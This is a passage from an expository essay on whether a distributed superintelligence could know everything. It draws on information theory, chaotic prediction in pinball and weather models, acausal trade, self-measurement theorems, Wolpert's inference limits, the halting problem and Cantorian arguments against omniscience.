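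I(M₀; M₁) ≥ I(M₀; M₂) ≥ I(M₀; M₃) ≥ … ≥ 0

Suppose a row of relays passes on a single bit, and each has a 1% chance of flipping it. After one relay, the output carries 0.92 bits of information about the original. After 100 relays it carries only 0.013 bits, and after 1,000 practically nothing.

The amount of information about the original message keeps falling as the message is passed on, but it can't go below zero, so it must level off. After many steps, any information that remains is therefore passed on almost intact. Wentworth proves that a step can preserve information perfectly only if some feature of the message is certain to stay the same, and that this feature then carries all the remaining information about the original. In a game of Telephone, for example, players might garble the words but always preserve the message's length.

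He applies this to physical systems by treating each layer of matter around an object, or each moment in its history, as a player. In a sealed box of gas, collisions soon scramble the positions of the molecules. The total energy, the number of molecules and the volume stay the same, so someone can still learn these much later. On this view, a mind far from an event gets a summary of it.

There is an exception when nature makes many copies. Wentworth imagines someone who cuts two strings to match the length of a first one, then two more to match each of those, and so on, with a random error of typical size σ in every cut. No string is reliable, but at each stage there are twice as many, so the error that the stage adds to their average has half the variance of the one before:

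σ²/2 + σ²/4 + σ²/8 + … = σ²

After any number of stages, the average is still as good as a single measurement of the original with an error of σ.

The theorem proves less than the comparison suggests. A commenter on the post calls the mathematics close to a tautology, since it mainly shows that a process can't lose information forever. The theorem gives no general way to find the features that survive, and no rate of loss. Astronomers can learn so much about stars because starlight crosses thousands of light years of nearly empty space, with few "players" in between. A mind could also build relays that correct errors. If each stage has three relays that fail independently, and the next stage takes the majority value, the original bit has a 97% chance of surviving 100 stages, compared with 57% for single relays.

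But someone has to install such relays before the event. Nobody installed any for the wind on a given afternoon in 1850, and its effects on the air have since spread through an atmosphere of about 10⁴⁴ molecules.

### Twelve bounces

The future poses a different problem, because no signal from it has arrived. Laplace thought that complete data about the present would be enough. Heninger and Johnson answer that the data are never complete, and that in chaotic systems small gaps in them grow exponentially. If the initial error is δ₀ and it grows at a rate λ, it reaches a size Δ that ruins the prediction after a time

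T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

How far ahead the mind can predict grows only with the logarithm of its measurement precision, so each time it makes its error ten times smaller, it adds the same fixed amount of time.

AI Impacts, the research group that published their essay, works through the example of pinball. Three round disks of radius R stand in a triangle with gaps of length L between them, and a ball bounces among them without friction. Suppose that two possible paths of the ball are a small distance db apart when it reaches a disk. They strike the disk at slightly different angles, and so leave in directions that differ by at least 2db/R. By the time they reach the next disk they are at least

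(2L/R) × db

apart. With L = 5 centimetres and R = 2 centimetres, each bounce multiplies the error by at least 5. An error the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows after 12 bounces to 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, or 2.4 centimetres. One path may then hit the middle of a disk that the other misses.

AI Impacts calls 12 bounces a limit in principle, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle rules out knowing both the position and the velocity of the ball exactly. For a ball of ordinary weight, however, the principle allows more bounces than that. If the ball weighs 80 grams and takes a tenth of a second between disks, the best compromise between position and velocity leaves an error of about 10⁻¹⁷ metres, so a perfect player on a perfect table could predict about 22 bounces. The number of predictable bounces grows only logarithmically with precision, so measuring ten million times more precisely gains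 only ten bounces. Using quantum mechanics to calculate the path would not help, because the calculation gives only the probability of finding the ball in each place.

Critics reply that a superintelligence could still outperform people, which is compatible with these limits. A person who judges the ball's position to the nearest millimetre loses track of it after two bounces, and a machine that measures to a thousandth of a millimetre loses track after seven. The machine does much better, but neither can predict 30 bounces. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) notes that chess leaves far more room for improvement before performance reaches a limit. Machines have beaten the best human players since 1997. The page also expresses doubt that people helped by simpler AI could compete with a superintelligence, because people are bad at many things that chaos does not make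 unpredictable.

A player can also avoid having to predict the ball's path. Professionals catch the ball on a flipper and aim it up a ramp, which keeps it out of the chaotic part of the board. Someone who could nudge the ball after every bounce could keep it among the disks indefinitely, but they would have to keep watching it. To cancel an error that grows fivefold with each bounce, they would need at least log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of new information per bounce. This kind of control replaces deduction with observation, so it doesn't support premise 5, and it works only where the mind can act.

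A mind could often still predict averages. It might not know where the ball will be after 50 bounces, but it could calculate how often balls leave on the left. Heninger and Johnson point out that this fails in some systems, where the averages drift unpredictably or depend on exactly how the system started.

### Whether more sensors would improve the forecast

The weather is a good test for a distributed mind, because such a mind could fill the air with instruments. A single 10-bit reading from every cubic metre of the lowest ten kilometres of the atmosphere would total about 6 exabytes, which is a large but conceivable amount of data.

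How much the readings would help depends on how small errors grow. In 1966 Jule Charney and colleagues reported that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days, and estimated that forecasts could never reach much beyond two weeks. If errors of every size doubled at that rate, halving them would always gain another five days, and sensors could keep extending the forecast. In 1969 Edward Lorenz described a harsher possibility, now known as the butterfly effect. Small swirls of air change faster than large ones, so errors in them spread faster. If an error needs a time T to spread from medium-sized weather systems to the largest, it needs only about 0.63T for the step before that, 0.63²T for the one before, and so on. Even an error that starts infinitely small reaches the largest systems after

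T(1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) ≈ 2.7T

Finer and finer sensors would then gain less and less time, and the forecast could never pass a fixed limit.

Vonich and Hakim (2025) review later estimates in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. In 2019 Fuqing Zhang and colleagues found that cutting the errors in a forecast's starting data to a tenth of their current size would allow useful forecasts about 15 days ahead outside the tropics. Falko Judt ran detailed models twice from almost identical starting points, and the differences between the runs stopped growing after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Heninger and Johnson put the limit of present forecasts at about 10 days, so on any of these estimates better data would help up to a point.

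Vonich and Hakim challenge the two-week limit. They used GraphCast, a machine-learning model that predicts the weather six hours ahead and feeds its output back in to predict further ahead. They started it from a standard reconstruction of the weather on a past date, compared its forecast with what happened next, and adjusted the starting conditions slightly to reduce the error. They repeated this many times for each of 732 starting times in 2020. The error at ten days fell by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. For a smaller set of 61 forecasts, they adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error over 32 days, and the model had useful skill for 27.5 days and some detectable skill for 33.

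Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the adjustments used the weather that the model was supposed to predict. By the data-processing inequality, what the adjusted starting conditions reveal about the following month could have come from the record of that month rather than from measurements made on the first day. Vonich and Hakim claim only that there are starting conditions that lead to such long forecasts, and they leave open whether anyone could find them in time.

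The adjustments may also have made up for GraphCast's own faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to a different model, Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, then adjusted the model instead of the starting conditions, which improved the forecasts about as much. In another test, they accepted a change to the starting conditions only if it helped both models. This brought the two models' gains much closer together. Changes that help both models are more likely to be real corrections to the data.

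A second doubt is whether these models treat small errors realistically. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) started a machine-learning model from several nearly identical states. Such small differences grow quickly in conventional models, but they grew slowly in this one, with no sign of a butterfly effect. A model with that fault would make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. In *Can AI-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) tested several more models, and none reproduced the effect in a physically consistent way. Some showed fast early growth, but it came from numerical noise. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning* compares a conventional model with four newer machine-learning models that produce a range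 of forecasts instead of one, and reports similar problems in those four.

Vonich and Hakim accept that GraphCast lacks the fast early growth, but suggest that this growth may matter less to large weather systems than Lorenz thought. In their favor, *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) points out that the standard picture of the butterfly effect comes largely from conventional computer models, which have their own flaws, so a machine-learning model isn't wrong merely because its results differ from theirs. It is still disputed whether the limit for large weather systems is nearer two weeks or a month or more. None of these results suggests that any number of sensors would let a mind predict the rain in Lagos on a given afternoon next year.

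### Simulating other universes

The boldest version of premise 5 needs no sensors. It appears in *The Hour I First Believed*, which Scott Alexander posted on his blog, Slate Star Codex, on April Fools' Day 2018. He presents the essay as speculation he can disown as a joke, but he works out its argument in some detail.

Alexander starts from the physicist Max Tegmark's multiverse of all mathematical structures, which Wei Dai suggested as a default, and adds that simpler universes exist "more" than complicated ones. In his scenario, nothing passes between universes, but in many of them a superintelligence takes control and has enormous computing power. Each can therefore list the simplest universes, simulate them from their starting conditions and rules, and see which other superintelligences they contain.

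The superintelligences can then bargain without contact, which Alexander calls acausal trade. Suppose two players in separate rooms must each choose whether to cooperate, and each has a perfect simulation of the other. Each can use the simulation to check whether the other would accept a deal and keep it, so they can make one without exchanging messages. One superintelligence might spare a young civilisation in its universe, and in return another, elsewhere, might make paperclips out of an uninhabited star. Alexander argues that it would be more efficient for them all to adopt the same values. They would then amount to one being, spread over all possible universes, that knows everything happening in each.

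If the being could learn about other universes by calculation, the speed of light and the event horizon would not matter. The data-processing inequality doesn't rule this out, because the consequences of a given set of rules and starting conditions are a matter of mathematics, like the digits of π, and a powerful enough mind can work them out.

By simulating a universe, the mind learns what some possible world contains, but it would still need to know which worlds exist and which of them it is in. Suppose it perfectly simulates one universe in which the mast on Mars breaks at noon and another, identical until then, in which the mast holds. If Tegmark is right, both universes exist, but the mind doesn't know which one it is in, so it still doesn't know whether to send a repair craft. It is like the eavesdropper who tried every key and ended up with every message. If Tegmark is wrong, some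 of the simulated universes don't exist, and the mind can't tell which from the simulations.

Alexander's rule that simpler universes count for more would let the mind assign probabilities to universes, but it would not supply observations. Simplicity also doesn't remove the need for information. A very short program can print every possible book of a given length, including an accurate history of the next century, but the mind would still need enough information to pick that history out from the others.

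*Universes Out of Sync* (Heinen, 2022) raises three other objections. The first is that a perfect simulation would be a real universe in its own right. Since Alexander rules out communication between real universes, a superintelligence couldn't read the results of its own simulation. This seems mistaken, because the simulation runs on a computer in the superintelligence's own universe, and the superintelligence can read that computer's memory like any other. But it can't check the simulation against the distant universe that the simulation resembles.

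Heinen's second, more serious objection is that an imperfect simulation would drift away from the original, like the pinball, and nobody could detect the drift because nobody could observe the original. Alexander could answer that a universe with exact, digital rules has an exact starting point, which a computer can copy without error. That answer works if the mind specifies the universe completely, but not if it wants to follow a particular universe and has only an approximate description of it. AI Impacts similarly concludes that acausal trade can't depend on any behaviour of the other party that chaos makes unpredictable, though agreements that don't require a detailed model might still be possible.

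As part of the same objection, Heinen notes that a simulation can only be as sophisticated as the hardware it runs on. Simple superintelligences would fall behind when they tried to simulate complex ones, so they would all have to agree on a maximum complexity, which they couldn't do until trade was already working. His third objection is that nobody has shown consciousness to be mathematical. That counts against the claim that every universe is a mathematical structure, but it matters less for access to information.

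The amount of computation needed may be the most practical obstacle. There are 2ⁿ programs that are n bits long, so each extra bit doubles the number of candidate universes. Under Krauss and Starkman's limit of 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits for the entire future, a mind could process a single bit for each program of up to 398 bits, which is about 50 characters of text. Running a program takes far more processing. By Lloyd's estimate, repeating the full history of one universe like ours would take about 10¹²⁰ operations, which is most of that limit. A mind could simulate only the parts that interested it, but it would need to know beforehand which parts those were. Superintelligences in universes with looser physical limits might compute much more, but they could not send the results here.

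## Whether any mind inside the world could know all of it

Suppose all five premises were true, so that signals arrived instantly, memory required no resources, the parts pooled whatever they saw, and the mind could carry out any calculation a computer can. Its access to information would then have no finite limit. It still might not be omniscient, because several theorems suggest that nothing inside the world could know every truth.

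### A map that includes itself

In 1899 the philosopher Josiah Royce imagined someone drawing an exact map of England on the ground in England. The map is part of the country, so it has to show itself. The small map inside it has to show an even smaller one, and so on without end. If the country were 1,000 kilometres across and the first map 1 kilometre across, the second map would be 1 metre across, the third 1 millimetre, and the sixth smaller than an atom.

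A mind that stored a complete description of the world would have the same difficulty, because its memory is part of the world. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains this with two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside it, and he can hold the whole game in his mind, along with every other game he might be playing. Emmy is an embedded agent, part of the world she reasons about and smaller than it, so she can't store an accurate, detailed model of it. In the standard account of learning, a reasoner lists all the ways the world might be and crosses off those that don't fit the evidence. Emmy can't do this, because even one complete description of a world is too big for her to store.

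If the world has N bits and Emmy's memory is n of them, the world has 2ᴺ possible states and her memory has only 2ⁿ. On average, each state of her memory has to stand for 2ᴺ⁻ⁿ states of the world. If 40 of the world's 50 bits are her memory, that is 1,024 states.

Compression sometimes avoids this problem. If a world of a million bits repeats the same thousand bits a thousand times, a few thousand bits of memory can hold the pattern and an instruction to repeat it. Royce's endless series of maps need not be a problem either. Programs called quines print their own complete text, which shows that a description can include itself without containing a smaller copy of itself. If the laws of nature and the first state of the universe were simple enough, a short program could in principle generate the whole of history, including the mind that stored the program.

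But compression works only where the world has regularities. Li (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, points out that a physicist can predict how a gas will expand without tracking every particle, whereas a random world has no description shorter than itself. Most conceivable worlds are random. There are 2ᴺ strings of N bits, but fewer than 2ᴺ⁻¹⁰ descriptions that are more than ten bits shorter, so no method can shorten even one string in a thousand by that much. Our world is far more orderly, but quantum mechanics seems to make some events random, such as whether a photon passes a filter, and a mind could record these only one by one.

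Unpacking a compressed description also takes time, and the computer that does it is part of the history it is generating. According to *Physical unknowables*, the physicist David Wolpert concluded in 2001 that the universe can't contain a computer that processes information as fast as the universe does. A mind can use shortcuts to predict some things, as astronomers do with eclipses, but it can't compute all of history before it happens.

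*Physical unknowables* also describes how the philosopher Karl Popper applied the story of Tristram Shandy to physics in 1950. Shandy, the narrator of Laurence Sterne's novel, can publish two volumes of his life each year, but they cover much less than a year. Bertrand Russell had remarked that if Shandy wrote for ever, he would eventually describe every day of his life, although he would fall further and further behind. A mind that tried to record everything, including its own recording, might likewise finish its account of any given day but never be up to date.

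Spreading the mind out gives it more memory, but the added memory is also part of the world it has to describe. The counting argument fails if the mind is infinite, because part of an infinite collection can be paired off with the whole, as the even numbers can with all the whole numbers. The theorems below would still apply to an infinite mind, since they don't depend on running out of space.

### States that look the same from inside

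Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved that an observer can't distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The theorem covers classical and quantum systems, and it holds whether or not the laws of nature involve chance. It makes two main assumptions:

- Whatever the observer knows about the present corresponds to something in the observer's own physical state, as a reading corresponds to the state of an instrument.
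- The observer is only part of the system, so the system has at least two states that differ elsewhere but leave the observer exactly the same.

*Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) bases the proof on two such states. The observer is in the same condition in both, so it has the same record, reaches the same conclusion, and can't tell which of the two is real.

Suppose a small world contains only the air on Mars and a barometer. In one state, the pressure is 7 millibars and the barometer shows 7. In another, the pressure is 6 millibars, but the barometer is faulty and also shows 7. The reading can't distinguish these two states. A second barometer might expose the fault, but both barometers could be wrong in the same way, so there would be a new pair of states that their combined readings couldn't distinguish.

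People usually dismiss such possibilities because they have reason to trust their instruments, and the theorem still allows them to learn a great deal by using those instruments. In *The View from Within*, Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves (2026) worked out how much an observer can learn in a model world of classical particles where nothing happens by chance. The observer is itself a physical system and learns about an object by interacting with it. If the observer knows the complete starting state of its instrument, it can learn everything about the object.

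An observer that knows less about its instrument learns less about the object it measures. If it knows the starting positions of the instrument's particles but not their momenta, then a repeatable measurement, meaning one that gives the same result when repeated, can reveal at most half of the object's variables, such as its particles' positions but not their momenta. This limit holds even if the observer has complete access to its own state. If the observer knows nothing about the instrument's starting state, it learns nothing from a repeatable measurement. No process in the model makes an instrument's starting state more informative, so extra instruments would help only if the observer already knew something about them.

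A distributed mind might assign one of its parts to watch the rest. *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* proves that the watching part still couldn't have a complete representation of the whole system, however much its designers improved its ability to observe and represent. A Moon station could monitor the stations on Earth and Mars, but to represent the whole system it would also need a complete account of itself.

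The mind could also expand until it was the whole world. Breuer's second assumption would then fail for the mind as a whole, since nothing outside it could vary while it stayed the same. But the mind would "register" its own state only in the sense that a stone does, because any change in the stone is a change in its state. Access requires some part of the mind to get the information and use it in reasoning. That part is smaller than the whole, so the theorem applies to it.

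A mind that doesn't include the whole world has to observe the rest through signals, which requires some physical interaction. *Epistemic Horizons From Deterministic Laws* (2024) describes an extreme case, a world with two types of system that never affect each other. A mind made of one type could have parts everywhere and still learn nothing about the other type.

### Two machines that predict each other

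Suppose a computer on Earth has to predict whether a computer on Mars will show a red or a green light at noon. The Earth computer must send its prediction to Mars by 11:00, and the Mars computer is programmed to show the colour that was not predicted. Even with a complete copy of the Mars program, the Earth computer can learn only that any prediction it sends will be wrong. It could be right if it kept its prediction secret.

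Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, developed a general theory of such cases. He starts with the set of all histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. An "inference device" is anything in the universe with two features:

- The setup, X, is how someone has configured the device, including which question it is to answer.
- The conclusion, Y, is its answer, either yes or no.

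The device can infer a quantity if, for each value the quantity might have, some setup of the device guarantees that it correctly answers whether the quantity has that value. Measuring instruments, forecasting computers and memories fit this description. The definition puts no limit on speed or computing power, so the results don't depend on chaos, quantum mechanics or the speed of light.

Wolpert first shows that every device has a yes-or-no question it can't reliably answer. One example is "Will this device conclude no?", because whichever answer the device concludes, the other is correct. Putting the correct answer into its program beforehand wouldn't help.

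The problem arises even if the question doesn't mention the device. In a deterministic universe where different states never lead to the same later state, one could take every state the universe could be in at noon with the device showing yes, and list what each would become by the next day. If the device is asked at noon whether tomorrow's universe will be outside that list, the correct answer is always the opposite of what it shows. Wolpert concludes that, in this limited sense, Laplace was wrong even about a universe without chaos or chance. Laplace's intelligence could avoid the problem only if it were outside the universe it predicted.

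The next theorem says that two devices can't both infer each other if any setup of one is compatible with any setup of the other. Suppose that they could. Earth's device would have a setup that guaranteed a correct answer to "Will Mars conclude yes?", and so

Y(Earth) = Y(Mars)

Mars's device would have a setup that guaranteed a correct answer to "Will Earth conclude no?", and so

Y(Mars) = the opposite of Y(Earth)

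Since the setups are compatible, some possible history contains both. In that history, Earth's conclusion would be the opposite of itself, which is impossible.

Wolpert defines a stricter relation, strong inference, in which one device can reproduce what another would conclude from any setup, much as one computer can emulate another. No two devices can strongly infer each other, even if their setups aren't independent. The proof uses the fact that if A strongly infers B, and B strongly infers C, then A strongly infers C. If A and B strongly inferred each other, A would therefore strongly infer itself, which is impossible because no device can reliably answer whether its own conclusion will be no.

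These theorems concern guarantees that cover every case. For any quantity, there is some possible device that can infer it. A single device might predict every storm on Mars correctly for a million years and fail only on the question about itself. A forecast can also allow for its own effects if the listeners don't try to make it wrong. For example, if Mars always showed the colour that Earth predicted, Earth would always be right.

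Spreading a mind out helps a little, because Mars might be able to answer the question that Earth can't. But if it can, and the two stations' setups are independent, Earth can't infer what Mars will conclude. If the stations combine their answers into a joint conclusion, the whole mind is another inference device, and there is also a question that it can't answer.

Even if a mind could know its next decision, that knowledge might interfere with the decision. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that must take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill and wants as much money as possible. Before choosing, it looks for a proof of how much it would get in each case. If it proves that taking the five would yield five dollars and taking the ten would yield nothing, it takes the five. The proof contains no error, because in standard logic "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false, and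 the agent doesn't take the ten. Löb's theorem implies that this agent will always find such a proof if it searches long enough.

### Complete data without an answer

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing showed that a computer can have all the data relevant to a question and still be unable to work out the answer. His theorem is now usually presented as the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop. For example, a program could test the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Its few lines of code determine whether it will stop, but running it reveals the answer only if it does stop, because a program that has run for a billion years might stop in the next second.

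The theorem assumes a computer with unlimited time and memory that follows fixed rules one step at a time. It says that no program can decide correctly, after a finite number of steps, whether each possible program will stop on each possible input. To prove this, suppose that some program H could. A programmer could then use H to write another program, D, which works as follows:

1. D receives the text of a program.
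2. It uses H to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input.
3. If H's answer is that it would stop, D runs for ever. If H's answer is that it would run for ever, D stops.

When D is given its own text, it runs forever if H answers that it will stop, and stops if H answers that it will run forever. H's answer is wrong either way, just as Earth's answer about the light on Mars is wrong.

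The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but a mind could still settle the question for a great many of them, and even for every machine with a finite memory. Like Dyson's hibernating mind, a machine that has N bits and receives nothing from outside must start to repeat itself within 2ᴺ steps, so if it hasn't stopped by then it never will. But for a machine of only 400 bits that could take 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ steps, about twice the number of bits that Krauss and Starkman allow for the entire future. The mind would also need memory for a copy of the machine and for a counter that could reach 2ᴺ, so no machine could check another as large as itself in this way.

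Distributing the work doesn't help, because one computer with enough time and memory can carry out the steps of a whole network in turn and get the same results. A mind more powerful than any computer would run into a similar limit. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter described such a mind, called AIXI, which no computer can run exactly. It considers every world that a computer could simulate, gives more weight to worlds with shorter programs, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Demski and Garrabrant call it "dualistic" because the theory places it outside the world it reasons about.

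*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains what goes wrong if the world contains a second AIXI. The worlds on the first AIXI's list contain nothing as powerful as AIXI, so the true world isn't on the list. If a distributed mind had one AIXI on Earth and another on Mars, neither could consider the true world, because it would contain the other.

### The set of all truths

Turing's proof uses a method that Georg Cantor introduced in 1891. Sven Aerts used the same method in 2005 to prove that an observer has properties it can't perfectly observe, a finding noted in *Epistemic Horizons and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* (2018). In *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation* (2016), Svozil uses a general form of Cantor's theorem to argue that a system with more than one property can't express all of its properties from inside.

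Cantor proved that any set has more subsets than members. A set of three things has eight subsets, counting the empty one and the whole set. The proof is less obvious for infinite sets. Suppose someone pairs each member of a set with one of its subsets. Consider the subset of all the members that don't belong to their own partner. If some member m had this subset as its partner, m would belong to it exactly if m did not belong to it. That is a contradiction, so no member has this subset as its partner, and the pairing has missed at least one subset.

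In 1988 the philosopher Patrick Grim turned this into an argument against omniscience. He restates it in *Truth, Omniscience, and Cantorian Arguments* (Plantinga and Grim, 1993), an exchange of letters with Alvin Plantinga. Suppose there is a set T of all truths. For each subset of T there is a truth about that subset, such as whether the truth that the mast on Mars is down belongs to it. So there are at least as many truths as subsets of T, and T has more subsets than members. T therefore leaves some truths out, so there is no set of all truths. Grim concluded that there can be no omniscient being, because what it knew would be such a set.

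Plantinga accepted that there may be no set of all truths but asked why omniscience should require one. On his account, an omniscient being knows every true proposition and believes no false ones. People can say that every proposition is either true or not true without collecting all propositions into a set. Similarly, mathematicians prove theorems about every set, though their usual axioms allow no set of all sets.

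Grim answered that logicians explain "every" as ranging over a set of things. He saw no clear meaning for "every proposition" without a set of all propositions. Plantinga replied that those explanations already rely on the idea of "every".

Grim also rebuilt the argument with properties instead of sets. It starts with a property that supposedly belongs to all truths and nothing else, and pairs each of those truths with some property. As in Cantor's proof, the pairing must miss the property of being one of those truths and lacking the property paired with it. There are therefore more properties than truths in the original group. But there is a truth about each property, so the group cannot include all truths. Plantinga denied that the missed property exists. It resembles the property of not applying to itself, which leads to contradiction whether or not it applies to itself. Grim objected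 that Plantinga had no general rule for deciding which such properties to reject, and that much of mathematics depends on the same kind of step. Plantinga admitted that he had no such rule, but thought it reasonable to give up whichever premise seemed least obvious.

Plantinga's most effective objection is that Grim's conclusion undermines itself. If no proposition can be about all propositions, then that claim, which is about all propositions, can't be a proposition. Lembke (2012) agrees that this makes the argument incoherent. Catterson (2023), in *Truth without truths*, also rejects the argument, because "truth" isn't a term that sorts things into a collection. Lampert and Waldrop, in *Grim Variations*, extend Grim's arguments to weaker accounts of omniscience, but they don't judge whether the originals succeed.

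Plantinga's reply works better for a God than for a machine. A God's knowledge need not consist of separate records, but a computer's does, and those records do form a set. Each record is a finite string of symbols, and one can put all finite strings in a single endless list. Cantor's theorem shows that no such list could include every set of whole numbers. Each of those sets either contains 7 or doesn't, so there are more truths of this one kind than possible records. Having infinitely many stations would not solve the problem, because they could hold only records from the list.

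Missing these truths would hardly matter in practice. Almost all of them concern sets so irregular that no finite description picks them out, and no part of the mind would need them to decide, for example, whether to launch a repair craft. A mind that lacks even one truth is not omniscient, but it could still know the position of every grain of sand on Mars.
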